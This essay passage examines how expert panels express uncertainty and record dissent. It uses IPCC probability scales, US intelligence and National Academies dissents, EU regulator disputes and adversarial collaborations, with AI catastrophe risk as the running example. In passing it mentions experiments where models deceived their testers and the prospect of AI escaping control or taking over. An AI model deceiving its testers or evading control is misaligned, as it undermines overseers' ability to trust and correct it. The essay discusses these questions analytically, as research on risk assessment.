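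Before 2010, the IPCC attached a number to each confidence level, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right. In 2010, after press coverage of errors in the 2007 report, the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2026). The Council recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes (IPCC, *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*), and Mastrandrea's team removed the numbers from the scale.

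### The likelihood scale

The IPCC's likelihood scale defines each term by a numerical probability range. The last two columns of this table show which terms would fit each camp's median estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 in the 2023 forecasting project.

| Term | Probability | Fits the sceptics' 0.12%? | Fits the concerned experts' 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | No | No |
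| Very likely | 90–100% | No | No |
| Likely | 66–100% | No | No |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | No | No |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Yes | Yes |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Yes | No |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Yes | No |

The ranges overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy. Authors with enough information should give a full probability distribution or a narrower range, such as 90 to 95%, instead of these words. They should never use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

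Authors choose a scale based on how much they know about the quantity. Mastrandrea and colleagues give six criteria, lettered A to F. The AI questions in the last column illustrate where each might apply.

| | What the authors know | What they should report | Possible AI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or can't be measured | Summary terms, with no confidence level | Would advanced AI systems escape human control? |
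| B | Its direction but not its size | Confidence if possible | Does AI increase the damage from cybercrime? |
| C | Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, and confidence in any assumption that matters a lot | Is the extra damage nearer $1 billion or $100 billion a year? |
| D | A range | Likelihood or probability of that range if possible, otherwise confidence | How much electricity will data centres use in five years? |
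| E | The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | Likelihood | Will a model reach a given benchmark score next year? |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles | What will the best benchmark score be next year? |

Under E and F, confidence should be high or very high, so authors don't have to state it. In practice, they sometimes give a likelihood with only medium confidence and say so.

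### An AI catastrophe in IPCC language

Suppose a panel that follows these rules assesses the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Its evidence consists of theoretical arguments about how advanced systems would behave, experiments on existing models, and experts' forecasts. Nobody has observed these advanced systems, so the panel grades the evidence as limited. The experts' forecasts differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so it grades agreement as low. The panel would write something like "AI could cause an existential catastrophe this century (limited evidence, low agreement)," and under the guidance it could not add a confidence level or a probability.

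That sentence is more honest than a pooled estimate that neither camp believes, but it is much less useful to the minister with the 5% threshold. Summary terms record that people disagree but not by how much, so the panel would write the same sentence whether the two camps were at 0.12% and 20% or at 0.001% and 0.1%, even though the minister could skip the safeguard in the second case.

If the panel ignored the rule and looked for a likelihood term that everybody could accept, it would find "unlikely". Both camps could approve the word with different numbers in mind, and an outsider would read the result as a consensus. The problem gets smaller if each camp has to choose the narrowest term that fits, because the sceptics would then say "exceptionally unlikely" and the concerned experts "unlikely". But the scale has no finer divisions below 1%, so it can't distinguish one chance in two hundred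 from one in a million. That difference may not matter much for a flood, but it could decide how much a government ought to spend on preventing human extinction.

Criterion F lists a "formal quantitative survey of expert views" as one source of a probability distribution, but it also calls for high confidence in the result, and a survey whose answers split into two distant camps is evidence of low agreement. The panel could instead report the survey as a fact about opinion, giving each camp's median and range without presenting either as the probability of catastrophe. This fits Mastrandrea and colleagues' further advice that teams decide early which topics need a range of views and which need a single collective view, and agree on how to handle them before any particular dispute begins.

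They also advise authors to grade causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. For Ines and Tomas, the panel would grade the two premises separately, so readers could see which had weaker support.

### Traceable accounts and private first opinions

The authors have to explain the terms they choose in a *traceable account*, a written explanation of how they got from the evidence to the certainty they assigned. It covers the evidence and the agreement, and may also cover the standards of evidence they applied, how they reconciled conflicting lines of research, and what they assumed. For the AI claim, it might list the experiments in which models deceived their testers, explain why the panel thought these were weak evidence about future systems, and give the sceptics' reply. A reader who thinks the evidence should be rated higher than "limited" would then know which step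 to dispute.

The review process adds to this record. According to the Background material, authors must answer every outside comment on their drafts, either accepting it or giving a reason for rejecting it. The IPCC publishes all the comments and replies once governments have accepted the report, so outsiders can see whether a critic raised an objection and how the authors responded. This is more than most expert panels offer.

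Disagreements among the authors themselves are harder to trace. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, and that people stick too closely to earlier estimates, so they suggest that every author write down an individual assessment of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. This is the first round of a Delphi study without the later rounds. But they offer it only as "one possible way", and they do not ask teams to keep or publish the notes. If five of twelve authors privately considered the evidence limited and then moved to "medium" during the meeting, the traceable account could fully explain the final grade without mentioning their first assessments. Publishing those assessments without names would fix this with almost no extra work.

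Traceable accounts also vary in quality. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a 2026 preprint, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, say that confidence statements made using the guidance often rest on expert judgment rather than a process others could repeat. For evaluating how well climate policies have worked, they recommend basing the grades on *systematic reviews*, which search for and appraise all the research on a narrow question by a published method. An AI panel could do the same for narrow questions that many experiments have tested. A systematic review would help less with the risk of extinction, because much of the literature on it is argument.

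### How IPCC authors use the terms

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts writing for the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle. Although 346 people opened the survey, many skipped questions. For each of seven combinations of evidence and agreement, between 210 and 247 experts either assigned a confidence level or declined to. When evidence and agreement are both low, the guidance calls for summary terms only, without a confidence level, but only 12% of experts declined to assign one.

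If the AI panel behaved like these authors, it would probably report its finding as "low confidence", which sounds as if the panel thinks the claim is probably false. "Limited evidence, low agreement" makes it clearer that the question is open.

Kause and colleagues also asked experts who write IPCC reports what range of probability certain phrases conveyed. They counted an answer as correct if it fell inside the official range. For "likely" with high confidence, 50% of the answers were correct, and for "very unlikely" with high confidence, 42% were. When they changed "high confidence" to "medium confidence", the figures fell to 18% and 20%. The experts had widened their ranges and moved them towards 50%, as if less confidence meant a different probability. The test was strict enough that an expert could be roughly right and still fail, since the official range for "very unlikely" spans only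 10 percentage points and the average answer spanned 16.

Physical scientists seemed to know the guidance best. About 87% said they were familiar or very familiar with it, compared with 64% of social scientists, but only 16 physical scientists answered that question, so a couple of different answers would have closed much of the gap. In the comments, some social scientists and engineers felt that the vocabulary did not suit their subjects, and one asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" AI researchers might ask the same about the "philosophy" approach to AI risk, because a dispute over which kind of reasoning to trust doesn't fit easily on a scale for findings.

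Scott Janzwood interviewed 14 IPCC authors and officials and counted the uncertainty terms in three special reports from 2018 and 2019. The interviewees disagreed about how the confidence and likelihood scales relate. One treated "very confident" and "very likely" as practically interchangeable. Most thought that authors use likelihood terms to report what a model calculated and confidence terms to express how much they trust the model. On that reading, an outcome could be "very likely" according to a model that the authors had little faith in. Some teams added uncertainty terms at the very end of the writing, under heavy time pressure.

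Janzwood found many summary terms in the chapters of the three reports, but in the summaries for policymakers they made up only 0%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the uncertainty language. Governments approve these summaries line by line, and far more people read them than read the chapters. Findings with low certainty nearly disappeared from the summaries as well. Interviewees explained that space was short, and one expected governments to ask why the authors were telling them things in which they had so little confidence. That question is sensible for most minor findings, but a possible catastrophe with limited evidence and low agreement is also the kind of finding that this habit hides from a minister who reads only the summary.

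### How readers understand the terms

In a 2014 study that Kause and colleagues cite, David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from IPCC reports to members of the public in 24 countries. Readers took "very likely" to be less probable than the IPCC's official range and "very unlikely" to be more probable, so their estimates were closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numbers next to the words, as in "very unlikely (0–10%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning. An AI panel has little reason not to do the same, since adding the numbers takes little effort.

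Even readers who correctly understand the probability a phrase expresses may draw other conclusions from its wording. In eight experiments with 4,150 people, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small possibility", which express a similar probability but draw attention to the chance that the event will happen (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, 2025).

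In one experiment, 481 UK residents imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist comments on a possible rise in temperature. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 48% thought the speaker disagreed with the other scientists, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it. The participants also used a chart of sea-level projections to choose a value to complete a sentence. When the sentence used "unlikely", 60% chose a value that no model had produced, compared with 11% when it used "a small possibility". Most of them could read the chart correctly, so they seem to have understood "unlikely" as describing outcomes outside the evidence.

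In another experiment, 802 people read a statement from the IPCC about warming of 3 °C and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 when the statement said "unlikely", 59 when it said "a small probability" and 62 when it said "a 10–33% probability". Rewording it as "It is likely that global warming will not reach 3 °C" did not help, as the average was 40. Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases, such as "a small probability", for small probabilities. An author could also print the numbers, since they drew estimates at least as high.

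These results may not carry over fully to AI. The participants were members of the UK public, not ministers, and the wording made no difference to how concerned the 802 people were. In the final experiment, with 873 people, the effect on perceived consensus disappeared when temperature forecasts from a high-emissions scenario exceeded what participants expected. An AI catastrophe is probably also worse than most people expect.

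The probabilities that readers attached to "unlikely", which averaged 19% in the first experiment and 24% in the second, matter more for the AI dispute. If a sceptic who believes the risk is 0.12% signs a statement calling it "unlikely", the public will read that as roughly the concerned experts' estimate.

### The ice sheet that nobody could agree on

The IPCC's 2007 report shows how authors can leave out an extreme possibility when they look for a number they can all support. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise global sea level by more than three metres. Much of it rests on rock below sea level, where warm water can melt it from underneath. In 2001, the IPCC reported wide agreement that a large loss of this ice was very unlikely in the 21st century. Satellites then showed glaciers in Antarctica and Greenland speeding up in ways that computer models could not reproduce,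 and specialists disagreed about whether the speedup would continue.

The IPCC's 2007 report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow, because the IPCC found no basis in the published literature for putting a number on them. The summary disclosed this and explained that the upper end would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in step with warming. It added that the IPCC could not rule out larger values or give an upper bound.

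Most people remember the range but not the caveat. The 2001 report had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. The two ranges used different methods and dates, but anyone who compared them would have thought the worst case had improved, at a time when many specialists were becoming more worried about the ice.

Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist, and three colleagues criticised this in the journal *Science* later that year. They argued that the drive for consensus had led the IPCC to play down uncertainty about how ice sheets work, and that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than another consensus. Oppenheimer later studied the episode with Jessica O'Reilly and Naomi Oreskes, using interviews and IPCC documents. They found that the projection was missing partly because new observations had made the IPCC authors less certain, and partly because of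 how the IPCC chose its writing groups and how those groups worked together.

It was defensible for the 2007 report to give no figure for rapid ice loss, since any figure would have been partly a guess and the report openly stated what it had left out. Even without an agreed number, it could have published the estimates of specialists who disagreed, with the reasons for each. The 2010 guidance moves in this direction. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that an improbable event can still be a large risk if its consequences are bad enough, and they encourage authors to report the extremes of a distribution, in numbers where possible and otherwise in words.

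By the sixth cycle, the IPCC had a separate category for *low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes*. The 2021 report on physical science gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 if emissions were very high. It assigned low confidence to a rise approaching two metres, but could not rule it out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. A dashed line on the chart showed this higher rise, well above the shaded likely range. One source for it was a survey of ice-sheet experts that used Cooke's classical model to weight their answers.

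This arrangement changes what the authors have to agree on. In 2007, they could include faster ice loss in the range only if they shared a view of how fast ice might be lost. By 2021, they only had to agree that nobody could exclude the bad outcome and describe how it might happen. The seventh cycle continues the practice. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) describes a group of chapters on possible futures that includes high-impact or abrupt changes, and announces an expert meeting on tipping points.

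An AI panel could borrow the category, but it should change the name. The IPCC defines the category to include outcomes whose probability is low *or not well known*, but the label covers only low probability. Few people object to this for ice sheets, but experts disagree about whether the probability is low for AI. If a panel listed an AI takeover under "low-likelihood" outcomes, the heading alone would side with the sceptics against Christiano. A heading such as "high-impact outcomes of disputed likelihood" would leave the question open, and the panel could print each camp's range and reasons underneath.

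## How can a minority view stay on the record?

An AI panel that prints each camp's range and reasons needs a rule about who writes them. Otherwise the majority can draft the whole report and decide how much of the minority's case to include. The US National Academies and the US intelligence agencies let a minority attach a *dissent*, a statement of its disagreement and reasons that is published with the group's report and usually names its author. European Union agencies and English courts instead have the opposing sides write a joint account of their disagreement.

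| Procedure | Who can put a disagreement on record | What an outsider can check later | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Academies reports | Any committee member | The dissenter's name and arguments, and any reply | Deliberations, drafts and reviewers' comments |
| US National Intelligence Estimates | An intelligence agency | Which agency disagreed and why, if the government releases the text | Often the whole estimate, and disagreements inside an agency |
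| EU joint documents | The scientific bodies in conflict | The contested points and each body's position | Most of the discussion between the bodies |
| Joint statements in English courts | Each side's expert witness | Points agreed, points disputed and reasons, often only through the judgment | The experts' discussion, unless the parties agree to reveal it |

### A committee member's last resort

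The National Academies advise the US government on science, engineering and medicine through committees of about 10 to 20 volunteers. Most committees reach unanimous agreement. *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), a packet from the US Environmental Protection Agency, reprints the Academies' rules for those that do not. The committee should first describe the disagreement openly in the main text. If that doesn't satisfy a member, they may write a dissent of up to 5,000 words as a "final recourse". The dissent goes in an appendix, and the introduction and table of contents must mention it.

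The dissenter has to stick to the committee's assigned question, represent the majority's views fairly and avoid inaccuracies. The chair of the committee that oversees outside review deals with any doubts about the text. Reviewers comment on the dissent as well as the report, but the dissenter, unlike the committee, does not have to answer them in writing. It is unclear whether all these rules still apply, because the National Academies' current review guidelines do not mention dissent.

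In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the Academies, recommended eight health services for women that insurers should cover at no extra charge. The services included all approved forms of contraception, as The Wall Street Journal (2011) reported. Economist Anthony Lo Sasso was the only one of the 16 members to dissent.

In an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Preventive Services for Women* (2011), Lo Sasso objected that the committee had barely six months, too little time for a systematic review of the evidence. The committee had sorted its evidence into four categories, from systematic reviews down to the guidelines of professional bodies, without specifying how much weight each category carried. Lo Sasso concluded that the recommendations depended largely on the members' preferences, and wanted no new services added until someone had reviewed the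 evidence properly.

The other 15 members replied in a single paragraph. They wrote that the committee had agreed at its first meeting to leave costs aside, that the dissent contained inaccurate statements about the process, and that no other member doubted that the recommendations were soundly based on evidence. The objection was mainly about evidence, so the point about costs largely fails to address it. Lo Sasso had acknowledged in a footnote that the law ruled out considering cost. The other members also didn't identify the inaccurate statements.

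Outsiders can check whether the report gives weights for the four categories, but they can't see the records that might show which side described the meetings correctly. According to the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, drafts and review documents remain confidential even after a report comes out. For closed meetings, the Academies publish only a brief summary of who attended, which topics came up and what materials the committee received.

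### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

National Intelligence Estimates are the most formal joint assessments by US intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, one or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies work through it together, and the heads of the relevant agencies consider the result. An agency that still disagrees can state its view in the text or in a "footnote". The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section requires estimates to include alternative views held by the agencies. Congress enacted that wording in December 2004, two years after the best-known dissent of this kind.

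In the autumn of 2002, shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorise war with Iraq, leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the intelligence agencies for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies delivered it in four weeks. Most of them believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

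The U.S. intelligence community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) records two disagreements about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) rejected the argument about the tubes and found no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a comprehensive programme. INR thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. It cited the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes, the Iraqis' unusual lack of secrecy, and the opinion of the Energy Department's technical experts. It accepted that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons, but refused to predict when Iraq might have one.

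After the invasion, inspectors found no revived nuclear programme. The dissent had already been useful because it separated the technical claim about the tubes from the conclusion. Readers could see that the majority's case relied on that claim, that the Energy Department's experts rejected it, and that the department still accepted the conclusion for other reasons.

However, few people could read it at the time. President Bush received a one-page summary in early October that mentioned the State and Energy view of the tubes, according to the National Journal (2006). Congress had access to the classified estimate. The public got a white paper, which the CIA released a week before the vote. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares it with the classified version. The CIA had left out the dissents of the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air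 Force (which disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's drones). Where agencies disagreed, the white paper used phrases such as "most analysts assess", and it explained the minority's reasons only once. It also dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings and omitted the list of confidence levels.

The government declassified parts of the estimate in July 2003, four months after the invasion began. Outsiders can now audit this dispute quite well, but they could not when an audit might have affected the decision. The procedure protected the dissent in the full document but not in the public version. The IPCC has a milder form of this problem, since its summaries for policymakers leave out most low-certainty findings.

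The estimate also shows that a lack of dissent can be weak evidence that a claim is true. The key judgments record no objection to the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that claim was wrong too. The Congressional Research Service attributes the failure partly to widely accepted assumptions and very limited reporting from human sources. When every agency relies on the same poor evidence, none of them has a reason to write a footnote. And because only agencies can dissent, an analyst's disagreement with their own agency may not appear in the estimate.

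### When two regulators disagree

Both American procedures depend on somebody choosing to dissent, but EU law requires certain bodies to document their disagreements. Article 30 of Regulation 178/2002 covers the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks. If EFSA and another EU scientific body have a substantial disagreement that they can't resolve, they must give the European Commission a joint document that clarifies the contested scientific issues and identifies the uncertainties in the data. They must also publish the document. A similar duty applies when EFSA disagrees with a national body.

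EFSA had to do this in 2023 over bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings. It had cut the *tolerable daily intake*, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk, by a factor of 20,000. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) derived its own value. BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023) compares the two values.

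| Source of the limit | Nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day |
|---|---|
| EFSA's previous temporary limit | 4,000 |
| BfR's own limit | 200 |
| EFSA's draft limit | 0.04 |
| EFSA's final limit, 2023 | 0.2 |

The stakes were high because people in every age group were consuming far more than EFSA's new limit. The UK's Committee on Toxicity estimates that both average and heavy consumers were taking in roughly 100 to 1,000 times the limit.

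The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had objected during a public consultation on the draft. In their joint report, EFSA and EMA (2023) list four points on which they disagree: what counts as an adverse effect, whether to rely on intermediate or apical endpoints, which studies to consider, and how to assess risk overall. An *apical endpoint* is a final, observable outcome such as a disease. An *intermediate endpoint* is an earlier change in the body that may lead to one, such as a shift in the number of certain immune cells.

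The list makes the dispute easier to work on. Suppose a well-run experiment confirms that a tiny dose of bisphenol A changes an animal's immune cells. If one agency counts that change as harm and the other doesn't, the result won't settle their disagreement. A study of whether the change leads to disease would be more likely to. Someone who saw only the agencies' conclusions might think they needed more experiments like the first.

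The joint report gives each agency a single position, so it cannot show whether experts within either agency disagreed. It also leaves the decision to the Commission. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a 2023 commentary, argued that the weight of the evidence clearly supported EFSA. In December 2024, the Commission banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food.

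### Joint statements by opposing experts

In English civil cases, each side often hires its own expert, although the experts' first duty is to the court. Rule 35.12 of the Civil Procedure Rules lets a judge order the experts to discuss the technical issues and then write a statement of where they agree and disagree, with a summary of their reasons for disagreeing. The parties don't have to accept what their experts agree on. Nobody may refer to the discussion at trial unless the parties consent, so an expert can concede a weak point without worrying that a lawyer will quote it later.

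An official practice direction, quoted in the law firm Stewarts' *The planning preparation and pitfalls of the experts meeting*, adds that the experts should identify any action that could resolve their remaining disagreements. According to The Academy of Experts' *Experts Joint Statement*, they should also note and explain any significant change of opinion. Of the four procedures, this one comes closest to making a dispute both tractable and auditable, because the experts have to consider what would settle it and a reader learns who changed their mind and why. However, the judge may be the only reader who sees the whole joint statement, since outsiders often see only what the judgment quotes.

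Joint statements can also fail to make clear what the experts agree on, what they dispute and why. Keoghs' *A hands off approach to joint Part 35 expert reports* describes a case in which the experts answered 41 questions, and the judge found only about two of them helpful for this purpose. Much of the rest advanced the parties' arguments, and the judge warned that a joint statement "should not be a proving ground for the parties' respective cases".

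St John's Chambers' *Part 35 and the Experts' Joint Statement* (2019) discusses a case in which another judge criticised a long joint statement by engineers. The statement had become "essentially a running debate on numerous points", and the experts had also exchanged up to five additional reports. A complete record of an argument can be almost as unhelpful as having none, because the reader must work out which of several hundred exchanges matter. A joint statement works best when the experts answer only a few neutral questions.

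### Does publishing dissent weaken a report?

Many scientists prefer to present a united position, especially on subjects where companies or campaigners are looking for reasons to doubt them. The public often takes disagreement among experts as a reason not to trust any of them. A lone dissenter can also get far more attention than their share of the panel justifies. If 15 members support a finding and one opposes it, a news story that quotes one person from each side makes the panel look evenly split.

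People can also quote a dissent selectively. The Congressional Research Service reports a worry that members of Congress would cherry-pick whichever view in an intelligence estimate suited them. In a 2025 assessment, US intelligence agencies concluded that the gang Tren de Aragua was probably not acting on the orders of Venezuela's government, although President Trump claimed that it was. According to CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request*, the FBI partly dissented because detained migrants had told interviewers that some Venezuelan officials were instructing the gang. The other agencies knew about these accounts but did not find them credible, since the migrants had reasons to give incriminating information. A politician could accurately quote the FBI's conclusion and leave out the other agencies' reply. But critics can use the full memorandum to correct the omission,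 because the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *FOIA win by FPF undermines new DOJ policy on journalists and sources* (2025) reports that the foundation obtained it through a records request.

The main reply is that a unanimous report is weak evidence of agreement if the panel would have published one even if its members disagreed. Suppose half of all panels agree and always publish a unanimous report. If 90% of split panels also publish one, because dissenting is difficult or embarrassing, only 53% of unanimous reports come from panels that agree (0.5 / 0.95). If 20% of split panels do so, the figure is 83% (0.5 / 0.6). Making dissent easier therefore makes a unanimous report stronger evidence of agreement.

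The philosopher of science Haixin Dang argues in *Minority Reports* (2023) that panels pushed towards consensus report only what every member can accept, as the IPCC did when it left rapid ice loss out of its 2007 sea-level range. A majority report alone still leaves out the minority's reasons. Dang recommends publishing a minority report alongside it whenever the panel cannot settle a disagreement in the main text.

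Dissent may also improve the majority's work. Dang quotes US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that nothing did more than an impressive dissent to make the writer of a majority opinion refine it. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk expects the same of scientific committees, because members who know a colleague may publish an objection have a reason not to overstate their evidence. John Beatty and Alfred Moore argued in 2010 that a panel's authority should come from the quality of its deliberation, which benefits from a minority that the majority can't dismiss.

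These benefits are plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Dang gives two cases in which scientists had the option of dissenting. The US National Institutes of Health ran panels on disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013, which produced more than 160 reports but only three minority reports. In the Many Smiles Collaboration, supporters and critics of the theory that facial expressions influence emotions tested it together on almost 4,000 people. They agreed in advance that anyone with a substantial objection could publish it alongside the results, but nobody needed to. The organisers thought this agreement had made people more confident about joining.

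Dang takes this as evidence that allowing dissent does not lead to a lot of it. That seems right, but the health panels' three minority reports in 160 could mean either that the experts nearly always agreed or that those who disagreed usually kept quiet, and we can't tell which from the published reports.

There is little direct evidence about how readers respond to a published dissent. Dang cites a 2014 study by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen, who found that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy. That effect is harmful if the dissenters are wrong, but if they have a good point, people should become less certain. We can't tell from policy support alone whether dissent made people's judgments better or worse. Researchers could learn more by giving people reports on questions whose answers are already known to the researchers, adding a signed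 dissent to half of the reports, and comparing how accurately the two groups of readers judge. They could also test how trust changes when readers later discover that a panel hid a disagreement.

Dang replies to the concern about fringe views that a panel whose members respond to reasons can separate serious objections from bad ones before publishing. That is convincing for a panel on hepatitis, whose members broadly agree about what counts as good evidence, but less convincing for AI catastrophe, because some researchers regard the other camp's whole way of reasoning as unscientific. A panel with 14 sceptics and two concerned experts might decide that the minority's view was too speculative to print, and a panel with the opposite membership might call the sceptics uninformed. A right to dissent that needs the majority's approval gives the least protection in disputes like this. The Academies'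 approach of limiting a dissent's length and checking its accuracy is safer, because an official can do both without deciding which side is correct.

The number of dissenters doesn't settle how much attention a dissent deserves. Readers should know that Lo Sasso was one of 16, but in the aluminium tubes dispute, a count of agencies would have been a poor guide because the most relevant expertise was in the minority. A panel can help readers judge a dissent by publishing the number of members on each side, their reasons, and what each member has worked on.

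Companies and other interested parties could use minority reports to manufacture doubt, as the tobacco industry did with research on smoking. Dang admits that this is a serious problem and that minority reports may not suit fields that special interests have already captured. Dang's partial remedy is to require members' signatures on both the majority and minority reports, so that readers can look up who pays the members. Signing conflicts with the reason for anonymity in a Delphi panel. A researcher at an AI company who thinks its safety tests are inadequate may tell a facilitator so in private but refuse to sign a public dissent. A senior colleague with less to lose could sign on the researcher's behalf, but an outsider would not know who first raised the objection or what that person had seen.

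## What do adversarial collaborations and adversarial summaries produce?

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together before any of them has seen the results. A dissent comes after a panel has finished its work, when it is usually too late to run a study that might have settled the matter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" in the 1980s while working through a dispute with Anne Treisman, his wife and fellow psychologist, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). He wanted an alternative to the usual exchange in journals, where one scientist attacks another's paper, the other replies, and neither concedes much.

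Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published a protocol for adversarial collaboration in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* The opponents agree on a first experiment and try to name results that would change their minds, at least somewhat. They also say how they would interpret results they don't expect. A neutral arbiter controls the data and writes all this down so that nobody can misremember it later. Everyone accepts in advance that the first experiment will be inconclusive, and each side may propose another after seeing the results. They all sign a single paper. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, up to a length that the arbiter enforces. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other.

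Naming the results that would change their minds makes the dispute tractable, and the arbiter's notes make it auditable. (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman called the method new, then apologised in an *Erratum* (2001) after learning that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done much the same in 1988.)

### The feminist bank teller

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

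P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction effect*. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people make it because they judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if people estimated frequencies, such as how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers. He blamed any remaining errors on the word "and". If you invite "friends and colleagues" to a party, you also invite friends who aren't colleagues. Some people may similarly have counted all the feminists as well as all the bank tellers.

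Hertwig suggested the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that people would answer correctly when they read it, while Kahneman predicted that they would still answer incorrectly. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data. Each student judged only one of the descriptions below. In the first experiment, students also estimated the number of high school teachers. In the second they made no other estimates, and in the third they ranked and estimated five other categories.

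| Average estimate out of 100 people like Linda | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Feminist bank tellers, using "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Feminist bank tellers, using "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman, since "and are" produced the same mistake as "and". Both sides had wrongly expected a third phrase, "bank tellers who are feminists", to prevent the mistake. Hertwig then proposed the second experiment, in which the mistake vanished for "and are", as Hertwig had originally predicted. Kahneman called this "a complete surprise" and designed the third, in which the mistake returned.

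Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes stop judging by resemblance. They still disagreed about why the extra categories mattered. Hertwig pointed out that these categories had lowered the estimates for bank tellers while hardly changing those for feminist bank tellers, so an experimenter could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing different categories. Kahneman thought that comparing categories encourages quick, intuitive judgment, and predicted that the mistake would return in the second experiment if the students were mildly distracted. By the end they were arguing about a question neither had asked at the start, and they had a test for it. Mellers and colleagues count that as success, because they think a collaboration should produce surprises and testable hypotheses and that the two sides need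 not agree.

Later evidence favours Kahneman on the original question. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect for Linda but no support for Hertwig's explanation. They did not find the effect for James, a character from the original study's second story. FORRT, which catalogues replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

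### Two theories of consciousness

The Linda collaboration used three cheap questionnaires. A much larger collaboration began in 2018, when supporters of two theories of consciousness met to plan experiments. According to *integrated information theory*, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain. In *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, in a sudden burst called "ignition" that involves the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

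Neutral researchers, the Cogitate Consortium, ran the study. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan in February 2023, four months before the consortium announced any results. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the full results two years later. The team showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull. Both camps had agreed on what would count as passing or failing.

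| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back, with nothing added by the front | At the front too | Both areas revealed the type of image, but only the back reliably revealed which way it faced |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image | A burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes | Some lasting activity at the back, and only the first burst at the front |
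| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and the areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | The planned analysis supported neither theory, and an exploratory one partly fitted workspace theory |

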